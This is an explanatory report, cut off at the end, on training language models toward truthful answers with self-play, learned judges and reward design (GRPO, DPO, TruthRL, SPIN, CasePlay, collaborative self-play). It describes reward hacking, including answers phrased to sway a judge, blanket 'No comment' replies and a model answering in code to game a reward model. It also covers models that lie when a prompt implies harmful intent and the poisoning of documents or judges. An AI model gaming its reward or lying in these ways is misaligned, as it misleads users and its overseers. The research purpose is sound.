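# Self-play and learned evaluators for improving factual truthfulness in language models

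## Truthful answers, self-play and learned evaluators

Self-play and learned evaluators are two ways of training a language model to state fewer falsehoods on questions without stored correct answers. A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of writing to continue text. Its developers can train it further by rewarding some of its answers over others. This is easy when they have correct answers to score against, but most real questions have none stored. In self-play, copies of one model, or one model in several roles, set each other questions, share information, argue or try to catch each other's false answers, and the outcomes supply the training data or the reward. A learned evaluator is a model trained to score answers without a stored correct answer. Many training schemes use both. With either method, the reward can rise because the answers have become truer or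 because they have become better at winning approval, and much of the research tries to distinguish the two.

### Truthfulness, faithfulness and honesty

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, questions such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They count this answer as false because their standard requires a claim to be literally true of the real world, not only within a tradition or belief system.

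Truthfulness is how far a model avoids making false statements about the world. Declining to answer (abstention) does not count as a falsehood, and neither does a true but irrelevant statement. Lin and colleagues accepted that a model answering "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, so they also scored informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

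An answer is faithful if the document it is based on supports it, whether or not it is true. Suppose a user gives the model a page of folklore that says broken mirrors bring seven years of bad luck, then asks what happens if you break a mirror. "Seven years of bad luck" is faithful to the page but untrue. "The glass breaks" is true, but it is unfaithful if the page never mentions it. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, so the term covers both kinds of failure.

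Honesty depends on whether a statement matches what the model itself believes. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, define a lie as a statement that the model generating it believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Belief is hard to define for a language model, so they looked for behavioural evidence of it. In one of their settings, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording was neutral and incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user meant harm. Because the model could evidently give the correct answer, they counted the wrong one as a lie. By the same test, the bad-luck answer is a lie if the model can be shown to treat it as superstition in other contexts, and otherwise an honest mistake.

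A model that gives a false answer despite knowing the true one needs different training from a model that never learned the answer. Wang and colleagues raised the average honesty rate across their five settings from 27% to 52% by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) on honest replies to unrelated prompts. This training gave the model no new facts about the test questions, so the improvement must have come from knowledge it already had. The same method can't teach a model a fact it never learned, though it may make the model more willing to admit that it doesn't know.

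### Why models state falsehoods

Lin and colleagues distinguish two causes of false answers. The first is a gap in what the model has learned. For example, GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Its training text contained plenty of arithmetic, but it had not learned a general method from it.

The second cause is that people write down popular misconceptions, and a model that learns to reproduce human writing learns to reproduce those too. *TruthfulQA* calls the result an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the training distribution (the body of text whose patterns the model learned). The training objective itself favours such an answer, so it is not a failure of learning.

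Model size should affect the two causes in opposite ways. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should have fewer gaps but more imitative falsehoods. The benchmark has 817 questions designed to elicit misconceptions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and the larger models answered them less truthfully. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

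The size effect may have another explanation. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, so the benchmark might simply reflect that model's quirks, such as trouble with odd phrasing. However, larger models did better than smaller ones on control questions that had the same syntax but involved no misconception. This suggests that imitation is a large part of the cause, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions probably exploit other weaknesses.

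### How often current models are wrong

Those results are from 2021, and current models no longer fail mainly on old superstitions. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five widely used chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's news report on the results, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted entrenched misinformation. Many of the errors were outdated facts stated with confidence. On 15 September, DeepSeek still gave Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online, even after it had published articles on those claims.

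The benchmark AA-Omniscience is more useful for estimating a rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. A correct answer raises the score, an incorrect one lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged, so the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68% and a net score of 46. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and left the other 10% or so unanswered or only partly answered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as available for general use.

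Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, because it gives few wrong answers. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it answers 11% wrongly and either declines to answer or partly answers the rest. These figures imply that it answers about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much more truthful by the definition above.

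Neither percentage measures how often models make errors in everyday use. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that models had largely mastered, so the remaining set is deliberately hard. Developers' own tests also lean toward hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates on these conversations are much higher than in production.

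### Rewarding answers to questions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its outputs. The model being trained, called the policy, generates several answers to a question, with some randomness so that they differ. A scoring rule gives each answer a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable. This cycle repeats over thousands of questions.

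A common form of the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains, the older method PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and GRPO does without one by comparing each answer with its siblings. For a group of $G$ answers to one question with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, let $\mu$ be the mean reward and $s$ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The advantage of answer $i$ is

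$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

An answer's advantage measures how well it scores relative to the model's other attempts at the same question. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and any other 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of every word in an answer according to that answer's advantage. The version in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) keeps the change small with a clip, which removes the incentive to move an answer's probability too far in a single step, and a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model.

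Under this formula, a question provides no training signal when all the answers in its group earn the same reward, so training needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. The choice of rewards also determines whether training encourages abstention. For example, a group of four might contain one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". If only the correct answer is rewarded, the abstention has the same advantage as the wrong answers, −0.58, and training pushes the model to guess. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, the advantages become roughly 1.51 for the correct answer, −0.90 for each wrong one and +0.30 for "I don't know", so training on that group makes admitting ignorance more likely.

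Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, works on pairs and needs no numerical reward. Each training item holds a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the frozen reference model, $\sigma$ for the logistic function (which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1) and $\beta$ for a constant that sets how tightly the reference model restrains the policy, the loss on one pair is

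$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model did. Only the gap between the two answers enters the formula, so the policy learns from whatever differs between them. If the preferred answer is true, the rejected one is false, and they are otherwise alike, the policy learns from the difference in truth. If the preferred answer is also longer or more careful in tone, the policy learns from those differences too.

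GRPO needs a reward and DPO needs a preference, but neither formula has a term for whether the verdict that produced the reward or preference was correct.

### The simplest loop without a key

*Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (Ryan Greenblatt, October 2021), a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposed letting the model supply that verdict itself. The proposed loop uses two copies of one pretrained model. The first answers questions, and the second, the judge, labels each answer as truthful or not. Training, probably by reinforcement learning, then makes the first copy's answers more likely to be labelled truthful. The judge is not shown a correct answer, so the later literature would call it a reference-free judge. It also has no special training for the job, unlike GPT-judge, the TruthfulQA classifier fine-tuned on human verdicts. The method is attractive because it needs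 only questions, not human labels. A commenter thought reinforcement learning was unnecessary, since one could simply fine-tune the model on the answers the judge accepted.

A model may be able to correct a copy of itself because recognising a falsehood can be easier than avoiding it. Wang and colleagues asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, and found an average AUROC of 0.82. This is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen honest statement above a randomly chosen lie, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the false statements were lies, in settings chosen because the model apparently had the right information. With an imitative falsehood, a false claim learned from human text, the judge was trained on the same text as the answerer and may share its error. If both copies have learned that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the judge approves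 the false answer and rejects the true one, and the update reinforces the error.

Greenblatt himself expected little improvement. He thought the model would likely adapt the style of its answers to make them seem more truthful when it judged them, and he didn't know how much real gain would come with that. The GRPO formula shows how this could happen. Suppose all eight answers to a question make the same false claim, four of them bluntly and four with a reference to "medical research", and the judge approves only the second four. The blunt answers then have an advantage of −1 and the others +1. The update is as strong as it would be if the judge had approved four true answers and rejected four false ones, but it trains the model only to change its phrasing.

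He also worried that any gain in truthfulness might not extend beyond the questions used for training. To test this, he suggested training one model on TruthfulQA's questions and another on unrelated ones, then measuring how much more the first improves on TruthfulQA. If most of the gain depends on training on the test's own questions, the model has learned about those questions but has not become more truthful in general. He planned quick experiments, and one commenter had heard of similar ones that helped, many of them unpublished, but could cite none. The post is therefore best read as a statement of the problem.

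It also sketched some repairs. One was to search a corpus such as Wikipedia for passages relevant to the question and show them to the judge, or to train the judge to reach the same verdict without the passages as it would with them. This brings in information that the answerer did not use, which partly answers the objection that both copies share the same misconceptions. But a judge that relies on a passage is checking faithfulness to that passage, so an answer it approves is only as true as the source. Another repair was to train a further model as an adversary that writes the questions and is rewarded for exposing inconsistencies between the other components. This would replace a fixed list with questions aimed at the model's weak points, but it would find no inconsistency where both copies agree on a misconception. A third idea, which used only prompts, was to ask the same question once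 after examples of truthful answers and once after examples written in the manner of a conspiracy theorist, and to train the model to answer in the second case as it does in the first.

A self-play loop needs questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, varied enough that it cannot just memorize them. It needs wrong answers to learn from, preferably ones that differ from the right answers in little except truth, and an evaluator that does not simply share the policy's errors. The loop also needs some protection against reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. A policy can do this by writing persuasively or by answering "No comment" to every question.

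## The limits of existing question sets and of questions a model writes itself

### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA's questions target misconceptions and come with correct answers, so they could be used for training, but there are only 817 of them. Lin and colleagues wrote them purely for testing models that have seen no examples from the set. Anyone who trains a model on some of the questions can no longer test it on those, and a model trained on a few hundred questions may simply memorise them. Some answers in the key are also disputable. An outside checker who saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with the key on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

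Training on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA needs no judge, because the model is rewarded for picking the true option. However, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that much of this reward is available without reading the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6%. The original format had one true option and several false ones, so a test-taker can discard any option that implies another. If one option says that "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and another says marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. A test-taker can also pick the odd one out, because the false options often paraphrase a single misconception. On the 256 questions they analysed, random guessing would score 22.4%, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% by applying these two tricks without seeing the questions.

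The benchmark's creators responded in *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) with a version that has one true and one false option per question, matched in length and format where possible. They also checked whether models had been using the tricks. If the extra options gave useful clues, capable models should have done better with them, but nearly all models did better with two options. They concluded that earlier results were probably valid. The check is weaker than it sounds, because guessing scores 50% on the new version, so a model could lose some helpful clues and still score higher.

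It is also weak evidence about models trained on the questions, since a model can learn shortcuts in training that an untrained model doesn't use. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the revised set, showing it the two options but never the question. The model picked the true option on 83% of the other half. Some of this accuracy may come from real knowledge, since many options are full sentences that a model can recognise as true or false without the question.

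To isolate the role of style, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a simple statistical classifier only six surface features, such as word count, hedging and the number of negations. It separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation mattered most. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is because the right reply to a question about a misconception is often "no", but it means a model can earn reward on this set by learning to contradict the questioner.

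Namjoo and colleagues showed that trained models pick up such cues. They built 131 test questions in which the false answer has the style of a typical true one and the true answer is a bare assertion. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full revised set was right only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. They then removed the pairs that most reinforced the cues, which left 476 of 790. The same classifier trained on the smaller set reached 45.0%, still below chance. HaluEval QA, a widely used hallucination benchmark, has the same problem as TruthfulQA. Its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, so length alone is nearly enough to tell them apart.

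### Questions that give no training signal

Even a perfect key is useless on questions that are too easy or too hard for the model. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question and gives each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. If a fraction $p$ of the eight are correct, the rewards have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

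| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The groups in the first and last rows provide no training signal. (Their standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A single correct answer among seven wrong ones is strongly reinforced, but the model has to produce it first. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, all eight samples will be wrong in about 66% of groups. At 1%, the figure is 92%.

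This is a particular problem for imitative falsehoods, because GRPO provides no correction when a model repeats a misconception every time it is asked, which is when the model most needs it. A question that the model answers correctly 95% of the time also provides no signal in about 66% of groups. As training succeeds, more of the questions in a fixed set become this easy for the model.

### Facts the model never learned

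If the model never produces the right answer, one could train it directly on the stored answer with supervised fine-tuning, which makes that answer more probable whether or not the model would have produced it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested how this affects a model's existing knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions without documents and varied the share of training examples whose facts were new to the model. The models learned the examples with new facts much more slowly than examples that agreed with what they already knew. As the models eventually learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

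One explanation is that training on an unfamiliar answer teaches the model not only the fact but also a habit of stating things it has no basis for, which may carry over to other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises later findings that fit this account. When asked an unfamiliar question, fine-tuned models imitate the responses they were trained to give to unfamiliar examples. Learning a new fact also makes the names in its answer more probable in unrelated contexts, so the model may produce them where they don't belong.

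Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, provide a more recent comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the factual questions in a benchmark called CRAG, then tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the average results when the model had no documents to consult, with abstentions calculated as the remainder:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
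|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on stored answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, right/wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the error rate by 22 points. About 15 of those points correspond to the loss of abstention, and the other 7 to a fall in correct answers. New knowledge may not account for all of that fall, because plain fine-tuning damaged more than the recall of facts. It also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.0% to 16.3%. Still, when the model could read retrieved documents, fine-tuning raised the average error rate by only about 5 points, as one would expect if much of the harm comes from training the model to state things it has no way of knowing.

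Reinforcement learning avoids this harm because it reinforces only answers that the model itself produced. For the same reason, it can't supply a fact that the model never states. When a question requires such a fact, the best available outcome is "I don't know", and whether the model learns to say so depends on the reward.

### The incentive to guess

Suppose the model's best answer to a question has probability $p$ of being correct. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and anything else receives 0, the expected reward is $p$ for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward even when the chance of being right is 1%.

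TruthRL uses a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing now has an expected reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above 50%. More generally, if abstaining earns $a$, guessing pays when

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

The three-way reward also creates a signal in some groups that have none under right/wrong scoring. If a group contains seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", right/wrong scoring gives all eight the same reward and the model learns nothing. Under the three-way reward, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. This only works if the model sometimes abstains, since GRPO can't reinforce a reply that never appears in the sample.

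The last two rows of the table show the size of the effect. With the right/wrong reward, which in this experiment gave −1 to abstentions as well as errors, the model stopped abstaining altogether and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones than before training. With the three-way reward, the error rate fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while accuracy fell by about a point. Nearly all of this improvement in truthfulness came from declining questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

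Accuracy did improve when the model could read retrieved documents. On CRAG, the error rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The right/wrong reward raised accuracy further, to 60.3%, but its error rate was 39.5%, so caution reduced correct answers as well as errors.

Abstaining more often is useful only if the model abstains on the right questions. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the rest, whereas the model trained with the right/wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them. Wei and colleagues also compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, a supervised method. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" if none was correct. That model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems, most of which the original model could solve. The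 TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved slightly more than the original.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. By the formula above, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should make the model guess when its chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. Abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. A reward of 0 gave the best overall score, but that score was accuracy minus error rate, which treats answers the same way as that training reward. Someone who considers a wrong answer much worse than an unhelpful one might prefer 0.5.

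TruthRL changes how the model responds to questions it can't answer, but the method still needs stored answers to distinguish correct replies from wrong ones.

### SPIN: learning to match a dataset

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets preferences from a fixed dataset of questions and written answers without scoring any answers. The model plays against its previous version $\pi_t$, which generates an answer $y'$ to each question $x$ in the dataset. The new version then trains on what is essentially the DPO loss, with the dataset's answer $y$ as the preferred one, $y'$ as the rejected one and $\pi_t$ as the reference model. The loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(d)$, where $d$ measures how much more strongly the new version favours $y$ over $y'$ than the previous version did. In effect, the new version learns to distinguish the dataset's answers from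 the previous version's. It then becomes the opponent in the next round.

Learning stops once the model's answers match the dataset's. At that point $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so every pair is equally likely to occur with the two answers swapped, which reverses the sign of $d$. Averaged over both orders, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\right]$$

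This is smallest when $d = 0$. Every pair has $d = 0$ if the new version is identical to the old one, so leaving the old version unchanged is optimal.

SPIN can therefore make a model about as truthful as its dataset, but it has no way to make the model more truthful than that, because its loss does not measure truth. If the dataset repeats a misconception and the model had the right answer, SPIN trains the model toward the misconception. If the dataset contains facts that the model never learned, SPIN runs into the problem that Gekhman and colleagues described.

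Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter chat model, using synthetic conversations, and reported a gain of more than ten points on TruthfulQA. The model did not train on TruthfulQA's questions, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. But they used a multiple-choice version of the test, which scores the probability that the model assigns to the listed true answers. Those answers tend to contain more negation and hedging than the false ones, so a model that had only learned a more cautious style would also score higher.

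### Asking questions of middling difficulty

If a fixed set runs out of useful questions, a model can write new ones. In most such schemes, one copy of the model, the proposer, writes questions and another, the solver, answers them. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. As the GRPO table shows, the solver learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right. The variance of a right/wrong reward, $p(1-p)$, is greatest when the solver succeeds half the time, so many schemes use a learnability reward, which is highest for questions at that level. A model that writes false answers for a detector to catch can get a similar reward for difficulty.

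*CasePlay* (2026), a scheme for medical questions, uses a simple version in which $p$ is the solver's success rate:

$$r = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

CasePlay gives a question a reward of 1 if the solver gets it right half the time, and 0 if the solver always or never gets it right. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen et al., 2025) uses a bell curve with the same peak, but it falls off faster, so a question with a 12.5% success rate gets 0.08 instead of CasePlay's 0.25.

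*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the proposer for the hardest questions it can find. One copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the proposer, writes instructions, another copy, the solver, follows them, and a separate reward model scores the responses. The proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, which encourages it to make impossible requests. After 1,000 rounds of training, one of its requests was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank. On factual topics, a question that nobody can answer might get the proposer just as high a reward.

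Success rates also don't measure a question's quality. *CasePlay* examined questions that an earlier scheme, SPICE, had written and that the solver answered correctly exactly half the time. A language model graded the quality of their reasoning and answer options, and 31.3% scored no higher than 0.6 out of 1. Training on a random sample of the questions raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 63.1% to 63.5%, while training on the same number of the better ones raised it to 64.3%. CasePlay therefore adds a quality score to the proposer's reward.

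The proposer may also keep asking about the same things. SPICE's questions drew on only about a third of the text in their source documents because they repeatedly focused on the most prominent clue in each. CasePlay first extracts up to four clinical points from each document and makes the proposer ask about them in turn, which raised coverage to 42%. Without this step, its final accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

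### Where the correct answers come from

A learnability reward helps select questions, but the solver still needs a way to determine which answers are right. The three schemes handle this differently.

Language Self-Play has no correct answers to check the solver's responses against. The solver's reward comes from a reward model, which estimates how much people would like a response. In some runs with a different reward model, the solver learned to score well by answering most requests in Python code, even when this was plainly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues dealt with this by having the original model also grade each exchange on seven criteria. These include whether the response is clear, comprehensive and likely to please the user, but not whether it is true. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following judged by GPT-4o. The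 original would win a third of comparisons against itself, with the rest split equally between ties and losses. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. Self-play can therefore replace the instructions, but the test measured which response the judge preferred, so it doesn't show whether the model's statements became truer.

In SPELL, the proposer reads a few documents and uses them to write a question and a reference answer. The solver then tries to answer the question using a larger set of documents. A third copy of the model, the verifier, votes eight times on whether the two answers mean the same thing, and the majority decides. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than judging it unaided. When Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 grade answers to mathematics problems, its agreement with a rule-based checker was 0.72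 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

SPELL's weak point is the reference answer, which it never checks directly against the documents. If the proposer misreads a document, the solver loses reward for reading it correctly. The learnability reward catches some of these errors, because the proposer earns nothing for a question when every attempt disagrees with the reference answer. SPELL also drops that question from the solver's training. But if the solver makes the same mistake in half its attempts, the proposer earns the highest reward for the question.

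SPELL improved all three Qwen2.5 base models on six tests of reading long documents, by 13.9 points for the 7B model, 14.4 for the 14B and 9.1 for the 32B. These tests measure how well a model extracts answers from supplied text, and SPELL penalises the proposer for questions that the solver could answer without the documents. It therefore trains something close to what this report calls faithfulness, and the results don't show whether the models would state fewer falsehoods from memory.

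CasePlay's proposer writes multiple-choice questions with target answers from 4,281 published case reports, each of which describes a patient's symptoms, treatment and outcome. The solver never sees the report, so it has to rely on the question and its own medical knowledge. CasePlay raised the average accuracy of a version of Qwen3-8B that had already had some fine-tuning from 63.1% to 66.2% across seven benchmarks. The largest gain was 6.3 points, on a test of clinical cases. The benchmarks have their own answer keys, so the gains are evidence of more correct answers, not just more agreement between copies of the model.

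The multiple-choice format may still waste some of the training. Chandak and colleagues found that options written by language models are often easy to tell apart without the question. A classifier that saw only the options scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark with four options, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for a total of ten, the classifier scored 41%, against 10% for guessing. CasePlay's proposer writes all its own options, so a solver could reach a middling success rate partly by comparing the options alone. CasePlay does score the quality of the options, but it uses the solver to do so.

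### Why facts need documents

A model can sometimes check a mathematical answer by solving the problem another way, but it can't work out by further reasoning whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

Suppose the proposer asks that question and the solver gives eight answers, of which five say yes and three say no. Without documents, a common solution is to treat the majority answer as correct. The success rate is then 5/8, and each false answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each true one −1.29, so the update makes the misconception more likely. If the proposer instead wrote the question from a medical review that found no link, the reference answer is "no" and the success rate is 3/8. Each true answer then has an advantage of +1.29 and each false one −0.77, so the update makes the true answer more likely.

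The learnability reward is the same in these two cases. Success rates of 3/8 and 5/8 are equally far from one half, so CasePlay's formula gives the proposer 0.75 either way. A proposer without documents can therefore be perfect at finding questions on which the solver is uncertain while the solver learns more falsehoods.

The *CasePlay* comparison gives this argument some support. R-Zero, a self-play scheme that uses no documents and treats the majority answer as correct, fell slightly from 63.1% to 62.4%. SPICE, which uses documents, reached 63.7%. The two schemes differ in other ways and the gap is small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

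### Errors that grow in a closed loop

In the trustworthiness section of *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research, with no experiments of their own, to discuss what happens when a model's errors feed back into its training. They warn that majority voting can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong, and that a model's confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy. Filtering by confidence may therefore keep fluent, confident errors and discard uncertain answers that would have been more informative. Contact with the outside world adds another risk, because someone could plant false information in the documents or tamper with the judge, and self-play can then repeat and reward the resulting errors over many rounds.

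In one experiment, several models each wrote 1,000 questions without any examples to start from. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had the equivalent of about 12 distinct kinds of question. Supplying a whole dataset as examples raised this to about 29. A model that invents its own questions may therefore cover a fairly narrow range, and training on them would not correct its misconceptions outside that range.

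Yu and colleagues also tested nine models as judges on 150 comparisons designed to expose judges that are swayed by length, formatting or tone. Without scoring guidelines, the models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, so several did worse than random guessing between two answers. With guidelines, it ranged from 64% to 84%. The samples are small and the comparisons were deliberately difficult, but the results suggest that a judge without an answer key needs at least a clear statement of what to look for.

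To keep errors from accumulating, Yu and colleagues propose rewarding individual reasoning steps as well as final answers, comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy, and flagging answers that change with the wording of the question. They have not tested these proposals together in a working system. Rephrasing would catch a model that is guessing but miss a misconception that the model repeats under every wording. Comparing confidence with accuracy could reveal such a misconception, but only on questions whose correct answers are already known.

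## Cooperative self-play that teaches a model what it knows

A model with a search tool has to choose, for each question, whether to answer from memory, search first or say that it is unsure. The right choice depends on what that particular model knows, so developers can't reuse one set of correct choices for every model. R-Tuning handles this by labelling the questions that each model fails. Collaborative self-play doesn't need a label for each choice. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) put several copies of a model in a group, reward the whole group when its final answer is correct, and train the model on the choices that tend to lead to that reward.

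### One asker and two helpers

The group consists of three copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They share all their parameters and differ only in their instructions and tools. The asker has no tools. One helper can search Wikipedia, and the other can search PubMed, a database of medical research. An exchange has four steps:

1. The asker receives a question and sends it to both helpers (ASK).
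2. Each helper can look for relevant passages (SEARCH) or rely on memory.
3. Each helper replies with a short answer, marked either as confident (ANSWER) or as a guess (HEDGE).
4. The asker sees both replies and their marks, but not which helper sent which, and gives a final answer.

A hedged answer always contains a guess, unlike an abstention. In one exchange about the source of the Eiffel Tower's iron, one helper searched and confidently answered "Forges de Pompey". The other did not search and gave Australia as a hedged answer. The asker relayed the confident answer, which was correct.

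If the final answer is $y$, the stored correct answer is $y^*$ and the helpers made $n$ searches, the reward is

$$r = \text{F1}(y, y^*) - \delta n$$

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the key) and recall (the share of the key's words that appear in the answer). "Forges de Pompey near Nancy" has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 1 against the key "Forges de Pompey", so its F1 is 0.75. The search cost $\delta$ is so small that it affects the ranking only of exchanges with equally good answers.

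All three copies receive the same reward, so a helper that is confidently wrong can lower its own reward if the asker prefers its answer to the other helper's correct one. A helper whose tool is useless for the question does best to skip the search and hedge.

### Keeping lucky guesses out of the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforced self-training (ReST), which generates many exchanges, fine-tunes the model on the best ones and repeats the process with the new model. Plain ReST would also reinforce lucky guesses, so they sampled 32 exchanges per question, grouped them by their sequence of actions and averaged the reward in each group. If the highest average was above 0.1, they trained the model on each turn of the highest-scoring exchange in that group.

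Suppose nobody searches in 20 of the 32 exchanges, and two of those end in a correct answer. In the other 12, the Wikipedia helper searches, and nine end in a correct answer. If a search costs 0.01, a lucky guess earns the highest reward, 1, compared with 0.99 for a correct answer after a search. But the average reward is 0.10 for guessing and 0.74 for searching, so the model trains on an exchange with a search. Averaging doesn't fully protect against rewarding luck, since a sequence that occurs only once has an average based on a single exchange.

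### When a confident mark is informative

Eisenstein and colleagues analysed a simplified game to find out when this reward makes the marks useful. Each helper either searches and answers confidently, or guesses and hedges. Helper 1 has the better tool for the question. After searching, the helpers are right with probability $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, where $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2$ and $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two. A guess is right with probability $\beta$. The asker takes the confident answer if there is exactly one, and otherwise picks at random. Each helper pays for its own search, which gives these expected rewards, with helper 1's first:

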